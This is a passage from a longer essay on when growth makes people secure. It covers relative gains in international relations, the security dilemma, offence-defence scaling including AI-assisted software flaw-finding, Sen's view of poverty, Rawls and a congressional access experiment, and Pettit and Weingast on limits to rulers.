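Whether growth makes people safer from attack depends largely on what their possible attackers do with their own growth. Scholars of international relations have studied this most closely, because states have no police to call. Robert Gilpin's remark about the relative positions of two states that are both gaining wealth came from a contrast he drew in 1975 between economics and politics. He thought that economists look at absolute gains, because their case for free markets is that everyone gains in the long run, whereas in politics one state's gain in power must be another's loss.

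Gilpin thought that wealth mattered too. Cohen, in *Robert Gilpin and the Early Development of International Political Economy*, quotes his definition of political economy as the interaction of "the pursuit of wealth and the pursuit of power". But Gilpin's remark about positions doesn't tell us how much a given change in position matters. A state whose share of two rivals' joint wealth slips from 50% to 49% has fallen behind its rival but may be no easier to invade.

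### Who gains more from a bargain

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued in 1979 that insecure states may turn down bargains that would make them richer. Each asks who will gain more, because the other could later use a larger gain against it. Liberal writers held that states hesitate to cooperate mostly because they fear being cheated, and that international institutions can make cheating easier to spot. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that these writers had misunderstood how the lack of a world government affects states' willingness to cooperate. On the realist view, a state may refuse even a bargain that everyone will keep if its partner would gain more.

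Realists have written the worry as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

A bargain's overall worth to a state can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a trade deal brings North 10 and South 12. If k is 1, the deal is worth 8 to North, so North signs. If k is 6, the deal is worth −2, and North would rather give up its gain of 10 than let South gain more.

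The American political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the worry generally weakens as the number of states rises. If North and South are the only two states and each starts with 100, the deal cuts North's share of the total from 50% to 49.5%. If there are ten states with 100 each, the same deal raises North's share from 10% to 10.8%, because North and South both pull ahead of the other eight. North might also lose by refusing, since South could sign with another state, which would reduce North's share to 9.8%.

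This arithmetic counts all nine other states as equally dangerous. If only South has an army on North's border, outpacing the other eight does little to make North safer. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected that conclusions like Snidal's rest on two inaccurate assumptions, and disputed that states compare the absolute sizes of their gains. When two states are unequal, equal gains leave the gap between them unchanged but raise the smaller one's share, so the unit of comparison makes a large difference.

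According to Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), most writers traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell used a simple game to trace it to the situation states are in. In the game, a state has reason to worry about a partner's larger gains when the partner could use them to profit from war, and much less reason when war costs too much to be worth starting.

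Suppose North and South each hold half of a province worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting. A trade deal would enrich both, but South more, and would raise South's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. War would then be worth 55 − 20 = 35 to South, which already holds 50, so North can sign without asking who gains more. If each side would lose only 2 from the fighting, war would be worth 53 to South, and the same deal would give it a reason to attack. In both cases North cares only about how much it ends up with, but in the second that depends on South's gains.

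Powell (1996) later argued that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the disparity is small, a state can't win enough by force to make up for its losses from fighting. In the second case above, North could remove the disparity by giving South 3 of its 50, which would leave South with 53 and nothing to gain from a war. If the deal had brought North more than 3, North would still be better off than without it.

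So rivals can keep the peace on terms that reflect the stronger one's advantage. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a similar point about India and China. If India accepts the status quo in their dispute, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, whatever goodwill follows. Both countries may gain from the calm, but what they get in the dispute itself is still relative, since more for one means less for the other.

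### The security dilemma

South attacks in these examples only when it stands to gain from war. Rivals can also frighten each other when neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar his windows without threatening his neighbours, but Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut them off from their colonies.

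Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" without being better off, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. The officer who wrote the memorandum recommended building. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, which would have given the same balance without the expense.

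Jervis thinks that states are better off than people in Hobbes's state of nature, who could be killed in their sleep, because states are much harder to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what a rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had the sea around it and stable politics at home, so it took a relaxed view of small wars on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions, so its minister Metternich claimed a right to interfere in other states before then.

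Jervis then argues that how much one state's safety harms another's depends on two variables, whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
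|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close | States still alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe. Most periods of history came closest to this |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away |

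Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves, at least until the fighting starts. In 1914 most European governments expected a short war that the attacker would win, so each had a reason to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this in 1914, their armies would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He places prewar Europe in the most dangerous of the four worlds, although the weapons of the time could have put it in the safest.

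Distance can protect a country much as trenches do. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. The American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without strong bases, so Japan was reasonably secure at home despite its smaller navy. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as a strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The arrangement protected third parties less, and the underlying problem became insoluble in 1941, when Japan tried to extend its control to Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

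### An attacker who must spend three for one

Jervis suggests judging whether attack or defence has the advantage by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on attack. If one dollar of defence offsets three of attack and a neighbour spends 30 more, the first state can restore its position with 10. If the neighbour treats those 10 as a threat, it needs 3.3 to answer them, and the first state then needs 1.1. The responses to the original 30 add up to only 15, so the race dies out, whereas Hobbes's frightened farmers, each wanting two more men than the other, would never have stopped.

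But Jervis's claim that a strong enough defence makes aggression next to impossible applies only to states "of roughly equal size". Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's capacity to win. A defender with a capacity of 40 is safe from an attacker with 100, which would need 120. If the defender later grows to 160 and the attacker to 1,000, the attacker needs only 480 and can win. The defender has four times its old capacity but is no longer safe, because it would now need at least 334.

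A fixed defensive advantage therefore protects the weaker side only up to a limit, beyond which relative strength decides the outcome. How long the protection lasts depends on the two growth rates. If the attacker grows 20% a year and the defender 10%, the attacker's lead widens by about 9% a year. Starting from 100 against 40, it reaches a limit of three to one in just over two years. If the two sides had started equal, it would take between twelve and thirteen years. Raising the limit to thirty to one would add about 26 years to either figure. The defender could use that time to make a treaty or find allies, but the protection eventually ends unless the attacker's growth slows to the defender's rate.

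The defender could escape this in two ways. Defense might become cheaper relative to attack as both sides spend more, or the defender might have a means of protection that works however much the attacker has. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of such protection.

### Nuclear retaliation

No state can reliably shoot down a large nuclear attack, but a state that can still retaliate after one gives its rival no reason to attack. Strategists call the forces that make this possible a second-strike force, and Jervis treats them as the equivalent of a strong defence. They were relatively cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. Both superpowers could have a second-strike force at the same time, and neither had to match every increase the other made.

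Submarine-launched missiles were the clearest example. One side's submarine missiles don't threaten the other's, so each government can decide how many to build by asking how much destruction would deter an enemy and how much insurance it wants. Jervis notes that the answer doesn't depend on the size of the other side's force. For deterrence, a nuclear arsenal is therefore closer to an absolute good than a relative one, because a country with enough missiles still has enough if its rival doubles its own arsenal.

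Jervis raised two difficulties with this conclusion. Other countries may take the number of missiles as a measure of power and resolve, and if either superpower believes that having more matters, it will matter in a confrontation. A side with more missiles might also fight a limited nuclear war, destroying the other's forces a few at a time. Jervis thought both worries depended heavily on what leaders believed, and that American leaders could weaken them by consistently calling such ideas nonsense. A good can therefore become relative because people treat it that way, even when the physical facts don't require it.

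The threat of retaliation also protects only some of what a country could lose to conquest. A threat to destroy an attacker's cities is believable if the attacker is about to destroy the defender's, but much less believable over a disputed island or a tariff. Even a country with the strongest second-strike force can therefore lose most arguments with a richer one.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press dispute the premise that a state's nuclear forces will survive a first strike and be able to retaliate. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles defeat the hardening, better sensors are exposing hidden weapons, and reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance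 that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017.

Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hits or misses independently of the others. About 166 silos survive if each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying its target, as in 1985, and about two survive if the chance is 90%, as with the newer warheads. For each extra missile it wanted to survive, the defender would have had to add about 1.2 silos in 1985, and would have to add 100 against the newer warheads. The defender must therefore compete on spending again, on terms far worse than a three-to-one advantage.

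Aiming two warheads at each silo was also difficult in 1985, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the second warhead (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*). Lieber and Press think accuracy removes that problem too.

Ludvik accepts the trend but doubts how far it has gone. Governments keep submarine data secret, so Lieber and Press relied on Cold War evidence about Soviet submarines, which doesn't show how vulnerable submarines are now. Their study of finding mobile missile launchers covers North Korea, and they admit that the results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Ludvik expects that great powers can keep a survivable force as long as they are willing to pay for it. China's buildup fits that expectation, whatever its motive. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) projected that China was on course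 to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited an American government projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

Smaller nuclear powers may not be able to keep up. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen, with the strongest able both to protect their own weapons and to threaten those of other states. The protection a nuclear arsenal gives, which had seemed not to depend on relative strength, would then depend on it for the countries that need that protection most.

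An attacker would still have to be very confident before striking. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is frightening. In the example above, two surviving missiles could destroy two cities, and few gains would justify that. Ludvik adds that great powers have several times considered a disarming strike on a small nuclear rival, but none of those crises ended in one. He attributes this to conventional forces, allies, norms and geography, most of which have little to do with how many silos would survive.

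Defensive technology can make matters worse here. A shield that stopped most incoming missiles would let its owner strike first and then stop the few missiles fired in return. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* uses anti-missile systems to argue that technologies have no fixed tendency towards attack or defence, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since the sea did much to keep Britain safe under very different governments. But it is a fair warning against counting every shield as a gain for everybody.

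### When both sides spend more

The three-for-one case assumed that the ratio stays the same however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a common definition of the offence-defence balance assumes the same. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million. This can fail with a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the attacker walks round it, while a wall along the whole border may stop him, so doubling the spending more than doubles the protection.

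In one model of a ground invasion, the border has a number of sections, and only so many troops can usefully fight in each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as will fit into a few sections. To break through, it must outnumber the defenders there by a certain ratio.

Suppose there are ten sections, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender. If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division in each section. The attacker puts a full division into each of two sections, loses two-fifths of a division in each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division in each section, which is enough to destroy a full attacking division, so no attackers get through.

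Software works similarly in their second model. A program contains a fixed number of security flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them. The defenders here are everybody with an interest in fixing the program. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defenders don't. With ten flaws and equal effort, the expected number of usable flaws first rises and then falls to zero. The formula is

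min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

where N is the number of flaws and A and D are the attacker's and defenders' efforts, measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expected missile attacks on a ship to be different. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target, hits on the ship rise without limit as both sides add missiles and interceptors, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors that don't get in each other's way. The table compares the three when both sides spend the same. For the missiles, it assumes that an interceptor works half the time and that a missile that gets past it hits the ship 80% of the time.

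| Capacity on each side | Divisions that break through | Software flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles that hit the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

When both sides raise their spending from 1 to 2, all three kinds of defender become less safe. Raising it from 5 to 10 leaves the border as secure as before, makes the software much safer, and makes the ship twice as easy to hit. So whether a general rise in wealth brings security depends on the kind of attack and how much the two sides were already spending.

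Under the invasion formula, a defender with five divisions stops an attacker of any size. Even an attacker with 1,000 divisions can fit only one into each section, and loses all of it. On this model, a small country behind a well-covered border stays secure however much its neighbour grows, as long as it can afford five divisions.

The result depends on the model having only one battle, and Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this limitation. They guess that several rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not studied the question in depth. They were considering growth on both sides, and their guess is much less comforting when one side has 1,000 divisions and the other has five. The defenders lose men in every section where they fight, and the attacker can send in another wave. Unless the small country can replace its losses, its five divisions only delayed its defeat,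 as the fixed cost ratio did.

### Artificial intelligence and software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that much of AI's effect on security would come through quantity. Once a program can find security flaws, running more copies is often cheap, and becomes cheaper as the price of computing power falls. In their model, a tool that doubles the number of flaws everybody can find has the same effect as doubling everybody's spending. Automated search should then help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their own systems, and help defenders after that.

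Suppose the earlier defender with 40 and attacker with 100 are searching a program that has 200 flaws. The defender finds 40 of them, a fifth, so the attacker can expect to use 80 of the 100 it finds. When the defender grows to 160 and the attacker to 1,000, the attacker finds all 200, but the defender has already found 160, leaving 40. The attacker's stock of usable flaws halves because it can't find more flaws than there are, whereas the same growth took away the defender's safety when the cost ratio was fixed.

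Whether 40 is much better than 80 depends on how many flaws an attacker needs, and a spy may need only one. To bring the expected number down to one, the defender would have to find 199 of the 200 flaws, and to bring it to zero, all of them. But this target stays the same however far the attacker's wealth rises above 200. In this respect, software security could become an absolute good, provided that the defender can find nearly all the flaws.

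The simple model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws while the search goes on, which is rarely true of a program people still maintain. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find a significant majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared. War on the Rocks published a shorter version of the argument without this condition, in which the defender will eventually find every flaw that anyone can find. The conditional version is easier to defend.

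Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws matters nearly as much as how many they find. In the model, the two searches are unrelated. At low levels of effort, this supports security researcher Eric Rescorla's claim that an attacker is unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it does little to reduce the attacker's stock of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that the best study at the time supported Rescorla's claim but did not settle the question. That study covered a period when people did much of the searching, and in 2019 people could still find flaws by hand that automated tools missed.

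If both sides use similar tools, they may find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, both find flaws in the same order. If the attacker finds 100 and the defender finds 40, the attacker then has 60 usable flaws instead of 80, and a defender who searches as hard as the attacker leaves none. The attacker is left with exactly its excess over the defender, as Hobbes supposed in 1640, until it has found every flaw. Overlap therefore helps defenders but also makes their safety depend more closely on keeping up with attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe regarded the short-term effect of automation as ambiguous, because more searching favours attackers at first and more overlap favours defenders.

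Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until people install the repair. If a software maker releases a repair on Monday and 900 of its 1,000 customers install it by Friday, the other 100 are still exposed, and the repair may help attackers work out where the flaw is. The model omits this delay, and finding flaws faster won't shorten it unless customers can also install repairs faster.

The effect of drones is harder to judge. A swarm could overwhelm a warship's defences much as missiles do. But defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that large numbers of drones would eventually favour defenders.

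Even if the balance shifts towards defence, states may not be better off straight away. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be small and quick. They do worst in between, where they pay for large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If AI moved some kinds of conflict from a strong advantage for attackers to a slight one, states might therefore become poorer and no safer, at least for a time.

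Weak parties have one advantage in software that they lack on a battlefield. A shop with no security staff gets the same repair as a bank, because the maker usually writes it once for all its customers. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore count defenders collectively, and the shop's safety depends much more on the defenders' combined effort than on its own capacity. In the running example, recipients with 100 could be safe from criminals with 1,000 if controllers with 10,000 looked for flaws and repaired them. The recipients would have no such protection from the controllers, who could find a flaw in the recipients' software and leave it open.

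## Absolute ends that need relative means, 1983 to 2016

A person can be safe without being safer than anyone else, but what she needs to be safe depends on what her attackers can do. The economist Amartya Sen described poverty in a similar way in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983).

British researchers had long counted the poor by listing what a household needed to stay fed, clothed and housed. By one such fixed standard, the share of York's working class in poverty fell from 31% in 1936 to under 3% in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend then set a poverty line 40% above the basic rate of state assistance, plus rent, and found that one Briton in seven was poor in 1960. He argued that needs change with time and place. Some later writers treated poverty as simply a matter of inequality.

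Sen welcomed Townsend's figures as a cure for complacency, but he thought the purely relative view was confused. If being poor only means having less than others, a collapse that affects everyone need not make anyone poorer. The Dutch famine of 1944–45 was so widespread that it hardly showed up in comparisons between people, yet it plainly made many people poor. And a man who can afford one Cadillac a day isn't poor just because his neighbours can afford two.

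Sen distinguished achieving less than others from achieving "absolutely less because of falling behind others". His example was a beach much like Hirsch's undiscovered holiday spot. A swimmer wants an empty beach, and knowing about it when other people don't is only her means of getting one.

His main example came from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in Smith's day a day-labourer "would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". The labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than his neighbours, and because of what they wear, that requires a linen shirt.

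Sen used the term "capability" for what a person is able to do or be. A bicycle is a commodity and being able to get about is a capability, but a bicycle may not give that capability to someone with a disability. In Sen's view, poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of the goods people need to have those capabilities. He thought an old or disabled person might need much more than others to take part in the same activities.

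Some of Sen's other cases don't involve shame. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car can find it harder to get about than it would in a poorer society, even though no car owner intended this. If every family's income rises by a tenth while the buses disappear, the family without a car can do less despite having more money.

### Townsend's objections

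Townsend (1985), in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*, disagreed sharply with Sen, as Bao and Liao (2022) recount in *Capability Approach*. Sen had written that where people starve there is poverty, whatever the relative picture. Townsend took this to rank food above every other need. He objected that people in all societies sometimes put other things before relieving hunger, and that Sen gave no scientific test for ranking needs. He also distrusted shame as evidence, because a community's beliefs about what is necessary may be mistaken, and researchers need to check them against observation.

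Sen (1985) replied that he had been comparing people, not needs. A man who can't satisfy his hunger is poor even if most others are hungry too. Bao and Liao think Townsend misread Sen, and the economist Yamamori calls the exchange "a duel of crossed wires" between two men who both identified with Smith.

Sen's reply answers the objection about hunger but not the one about shame. A man who has never expected to own a decent shirt may feel no shame without one, even though employers still turn him away. A safer claim is that the labourer needs a shirt to find work and be admitted to places, because an observer can check this.

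Bao and Liao add their own objection that some capabilities may themselves be relative, as education is for job-seekers. Sen could reply that a diploma is a means, like the shirt, and that the end is a decent job. This reply works unless the end is one of Cass's position-defined goods, such as having the final say.

### From shirts to lawyers

Suppose a tenant wants a fair hearing in a dispute with her landlord, meaning that the judge understands her case well enough to decide it on its merits. The landlord can have one too, so they are not competing for it as they are for the verdict. But how much help she needs depends on how much he has. She may manage by herself if he turns up alone, but if his lawyer submits forty pages about one clause of the lease, she needs someone who can understand them.

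A simple formula fits both the shirt and the lawyer:

amount needed = a + b × (what the others have)

Here a is the part of the requirement that doesn't depend on other people, and b is how much the requirement rises as their means grow. For a bowl of rice, b is close to zero. For a tenant who doesn't speak the court's language, a is larger because she also needs an interpreter. In the earlier example of a three-to-one cost ratio, where the defender needed a third of the attacker's capacity, a is 0 and b is one third.

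In the running example, suppose a fair hearing costs recipients 5, plus 5% of what the controllers have to spend. At the start, when controllers have 100, a hearing costs 10, which is all the recipients have. Later, when controllers have 10,000, it costs 505, and the recipients have only 100. If both sides had grown tenfold, a hearing would have cost 55, and the recipients could have paid for it with 45 left over. Growth at the same rate on both sides can therefore secure an absolute end even when the means are partly relative, because the fixed part of the cost becomes a smaller share of what the recipients have.

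The parallel between the shirt and a lawsuit weakens because other people don't buy their shirts to make the labourer look bad. When he buys one, nobody responds by buying a finer one, so he can stop spending. Sen noted that requirements follow a community's wealth slowly and in no simple way. They also depend on what ordinary people wear, so the richest man's wardrobe hardly matters. It isn't always obvious whose habits set the standard. Peacock, who compares the communities that Sen, Smith and Townsend had in mind, argues that Sen's approach even allows for an "affluent poor". In a lawsuit, the standard clearly comes from one opponent, however rich he is, and he can respond by spending more.

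Suppose the landlord always spends twice what the tenant spends, and a fair hearing costs her 5 plus half of his spending. If she spends 10, he spends 20 and she needs 15. If she spends 15, he spends 30 and she needs 20. However much she spends, she is 5 short. If a hearing instead costs her 5 plus 40% of his spending, she has enough once she spends 25, because he then spends 50 and she needs 5 plus 20. Whether the amount she needs levels off depends on how much he spends in response and how much his spending raises the cost of a fair hearing.

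The benefit of spending more on a lawsuit often levels off. A dispute about a lease involves a limited number of documents and witnesses, and once the judge has understood them, another lawyer adds little. A rich opponent can still raise new points or hire more experts, so courts limit pages and speaking time, and some countries pay for poor people's lawyers. Clothes can also become a contest, as they did for Frank's job applicants. The important difference is whether somebody gains from keeping the other person below the standard, as happens in most lawsuits and every war.

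### Room in public debate

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that political influence depended on other people's means in a way that most freedoms did not. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he distinguished a liberty from its worth, which is how much a person can do with it. A rich woman and a poor one may have the same freedom to travel, but the rich one can do more with it. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, as long as the inequalities in wealth benefited the worst off, a condition he called the difference principle.

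Rawls made an exception for political liberties such as voting, running for office and political speech. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture from the early 1980s reprinted in *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that these must have their "fair value", meaning that citizens in every social position should have a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence decisions.

Rawls argued that public debate has limited room, so people with greater means can combine and exclude those with less. This doesn't apply to travel or worship. Suppose a weekly newspaper prints 20 letters, chosen at random from those it receives. If tenants and landlords each send 20, the tenants can expect ten of theirs to be printed. If the landlords instead send 380 by paying people to write them, the tenants can expect one, though they are as free to write as before and the editor still chooses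 at random.

Rawls doubted that the difference principle was enough to protect the political influence of the worst off. A policy could raise their incomes while raising other people's so much more that the worst off lost their say. Recipients in the running example are in that position. He proposed public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media. He accepted unequal wealth as long as it didn't shut people out of politics.

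The US Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which struck down limits on campaign spending. The court held that restricting some people's speech to enhance the "relative voice" of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Rawls criticised the decision because he thought a government could regulate how much money people put into campaigns as long as it didn't restrict what they said or burden some political groups more than others.

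The internet has weakened his premise in one respect, since anyone can now publish a letter. But a published letter may still go unread, because readers and officials have no more hours in the day than they had in 1971.

### Donors and congressional offices

Rawls's worry combines two claims, that money helps people get a hearing and that one person's hearing leaves less room for another's. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested the first in a field experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. Earlier researchers struggled to tell whether donations made politicians listen or whether donors gave to politicians who already agreed with them.

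In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American organisation seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the visitors had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one at random from each group. The organisation told the chosen offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the others that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same. They did not name the visitors, state how much they had given, or claim that the visitors had given to that politician.

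The table shows how many offices granted a meeting with someone of a given rank or higher, calculated from the published percentages.

| Most senior person at the meeting | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) | Chance of so large a gap if the label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% (3) | 7.8% (5) | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% (3) | 12.5% (8) | 0.6% |
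| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% (7) | 18.8% (12) | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% (55) | 48.4% (31) | 26% |

People labelled as donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. They were about five times as likely to see the politician or the chief of staff, although that estimate is based on only eleven meetings. Because Kalla and Broockman assigned the label at random, shared opinions between donors and politicians can't explain the gap.

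The experiment shows much less about relative wealth. Every visitor was in fact a donor, and the emails mentioned no amounts, so it can't show whether giving more than others gets someone further than just giving. The donor label may have worked like Smith's shirt, marking everyone who had it equally as a person worth seeing. Kalla and Broockman expect bigger donors to get even better access, since these visitors were neither rich nor well known, but their experiment included no big donors.

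The experiment did not test the second claim, about crowding out, either. Kalla and Broockman infer from officials' limited time that an hour with one group is an hour less for others. But they changed the label only for CREDO's visitors and did not measure whom the offices turned away. If every group that wrote to Congress could call its members donors, senior staff might see more people, or the label might stop helping anyone.

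The experiment doesn't settle why the label helped. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject. It also doesn't show that meetings change policy. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, the proportion was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

Money can also help people get access to legislators without any donation. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a later study that uses records of foreign lobbying, describes legislators as needing both electoral support and information about policy. A group that can afford researchers can offer that information even where the law forbids it to give to campaigns.

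### Living at another's mercy

A hearing is of limited use to someone whose opponent can ignore the result. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argued that people are unfree whenever somebody else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, meaning without having to consider their interests. He called this domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, the bridge keeper dominates the walker to some extent even while he leaves the gate open. If the controllers treat the recipients well only because they feel like it, the recipients are well off but not free in Pettit's sense.

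Pettit wrote that people who are free from domination can look others in the eye, without having to flatter or fear them. That is an absolute end much like the labourer's, and everyone in a society could reach it together. But Pettit held that a person's freedom from domination depends on her powers relative to those of others. If her employer becomes able to blacklist her with every firm in town, she loses some of this freedom, even though her savings and skills have not changed.

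This gave Pettit an argument for equality that doesn't rely on envy or on fairness for its own sake. Extra power adds little to the freedom of someone who already has enough to keep others from interfering, and it may let her interfere with people who have less. A government trying to maximize freedom from domination would therefore tend to spread protection evenly.

Pettit did not think freedom from domination required equal wealth. If a worker has unemployment insurance, a union and a law against unfair dismissal, her employer may double his fortune without gaining more control over her. But if he can use the new money to get the law repealed, his wealth threatens her, and she also needs the limits Rawls proposed on money in politics.

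Pettit described two ways to protect people from domination. One is to give the weaker side enough means to defend itself, which at best gives the stronger side more to lose by interfering. The other, which he preferred, is an authority that stops either side from interfering arbitrarily with the other, much as Hobbes's sovereign did for the two farmers. Unlike Hobbes, Pettit wanted constitutional limits on this authority and ways for citizens to contest its decisions, so that it would not dominate them too.

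## Limits on rulers and the people who enforce them, 1993 to 2026

Pettit's authority protects the weak only if someone can hold it to its limits. Hobbes thought nobody could, because the sovereign controls the armed forces. More recent writers have argued that a ruler's subjects and servants can do it together, even though each is far weaker than the ruler.

A ruler may also restrain himself for profit, as Hobbes had pointed out. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the American economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits who settle down. A bandit passing through a village takes the whole harvest, but one who stays gets more by taking part of it each year, because farmers who keep nothing stop planting. If a harvest is worth 100, he might collect 40 every year instead of 100 once, but he still chooses the share that brings him the most over time.

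### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, looked for a limit on rulers that would hold even when they would gain by breaking it. He treated the policing of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what the others will do.

The model has one ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler decides whether to violate the rights of one group, both or neither, for instance by seizing property. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him or acquiesce. A group gives something up by challenging him, and he falls if, and only if, both challenge him.

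For example, suppose each group has 10 and holding office is worth 6 to the ruler. A seizure moves 3 from a group to the ruler, and each group that challenges the ruler loses 1. If both groups challenge, the victims get their property back and the ruler ends up with nothing.

| | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects everyone's rights | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| He takes from A, and nobody challenges | 9 | 7 | 10 |
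| He takes from A, and only A challenges | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| He takes from A, and only B challenges | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| He takes from A, and both challenge | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B gets 10 if it stands by and 9 if it challenges the ruler, whatever A does, so it stands by. A can see this, and challenging alone would only lower its payoff from 7 to 6, so A acquiesces too and the ruler keeps the 3.

Taking from both groups at once is riskier for the ruler. Each group then has 7 if neither challenges and 9 if both do, so both would gain by acting together. But a group that challenges alone ends up with 6, so each will challenge only if it expects the other to. A ruler who takes from one group at a time avoids this danger, and he can make himself safer by giving B a share of what he took from A.

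The outcome can change if the same situation comes up every year. Suppose the groups expect each other to resist any violation, and a group that stands by once can't count on help again. If B deserts A this year, it saves 1, but the ruler can then take 3 a year from each group. Even if B gives each year only half the weight of the year before, those future losses are worth 3 to it today (1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 and so on). B would therefore challenge the ruler, who expects this and leaves A alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is in officials' own interest.

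A person in group A may own one cow and be unable to resist anyone, and even her whole group would lose if it challenged the ruler alone. She is safe because the ruler needs the acquiescence of at least one group and expects both to withdraw it if he robs her. Her protection comes from many people's readiness to withdraw their support at the same moment, which neither she nor her group owns. That readiness can vanish without anyone getting poorer if people stop expecting it of one another.

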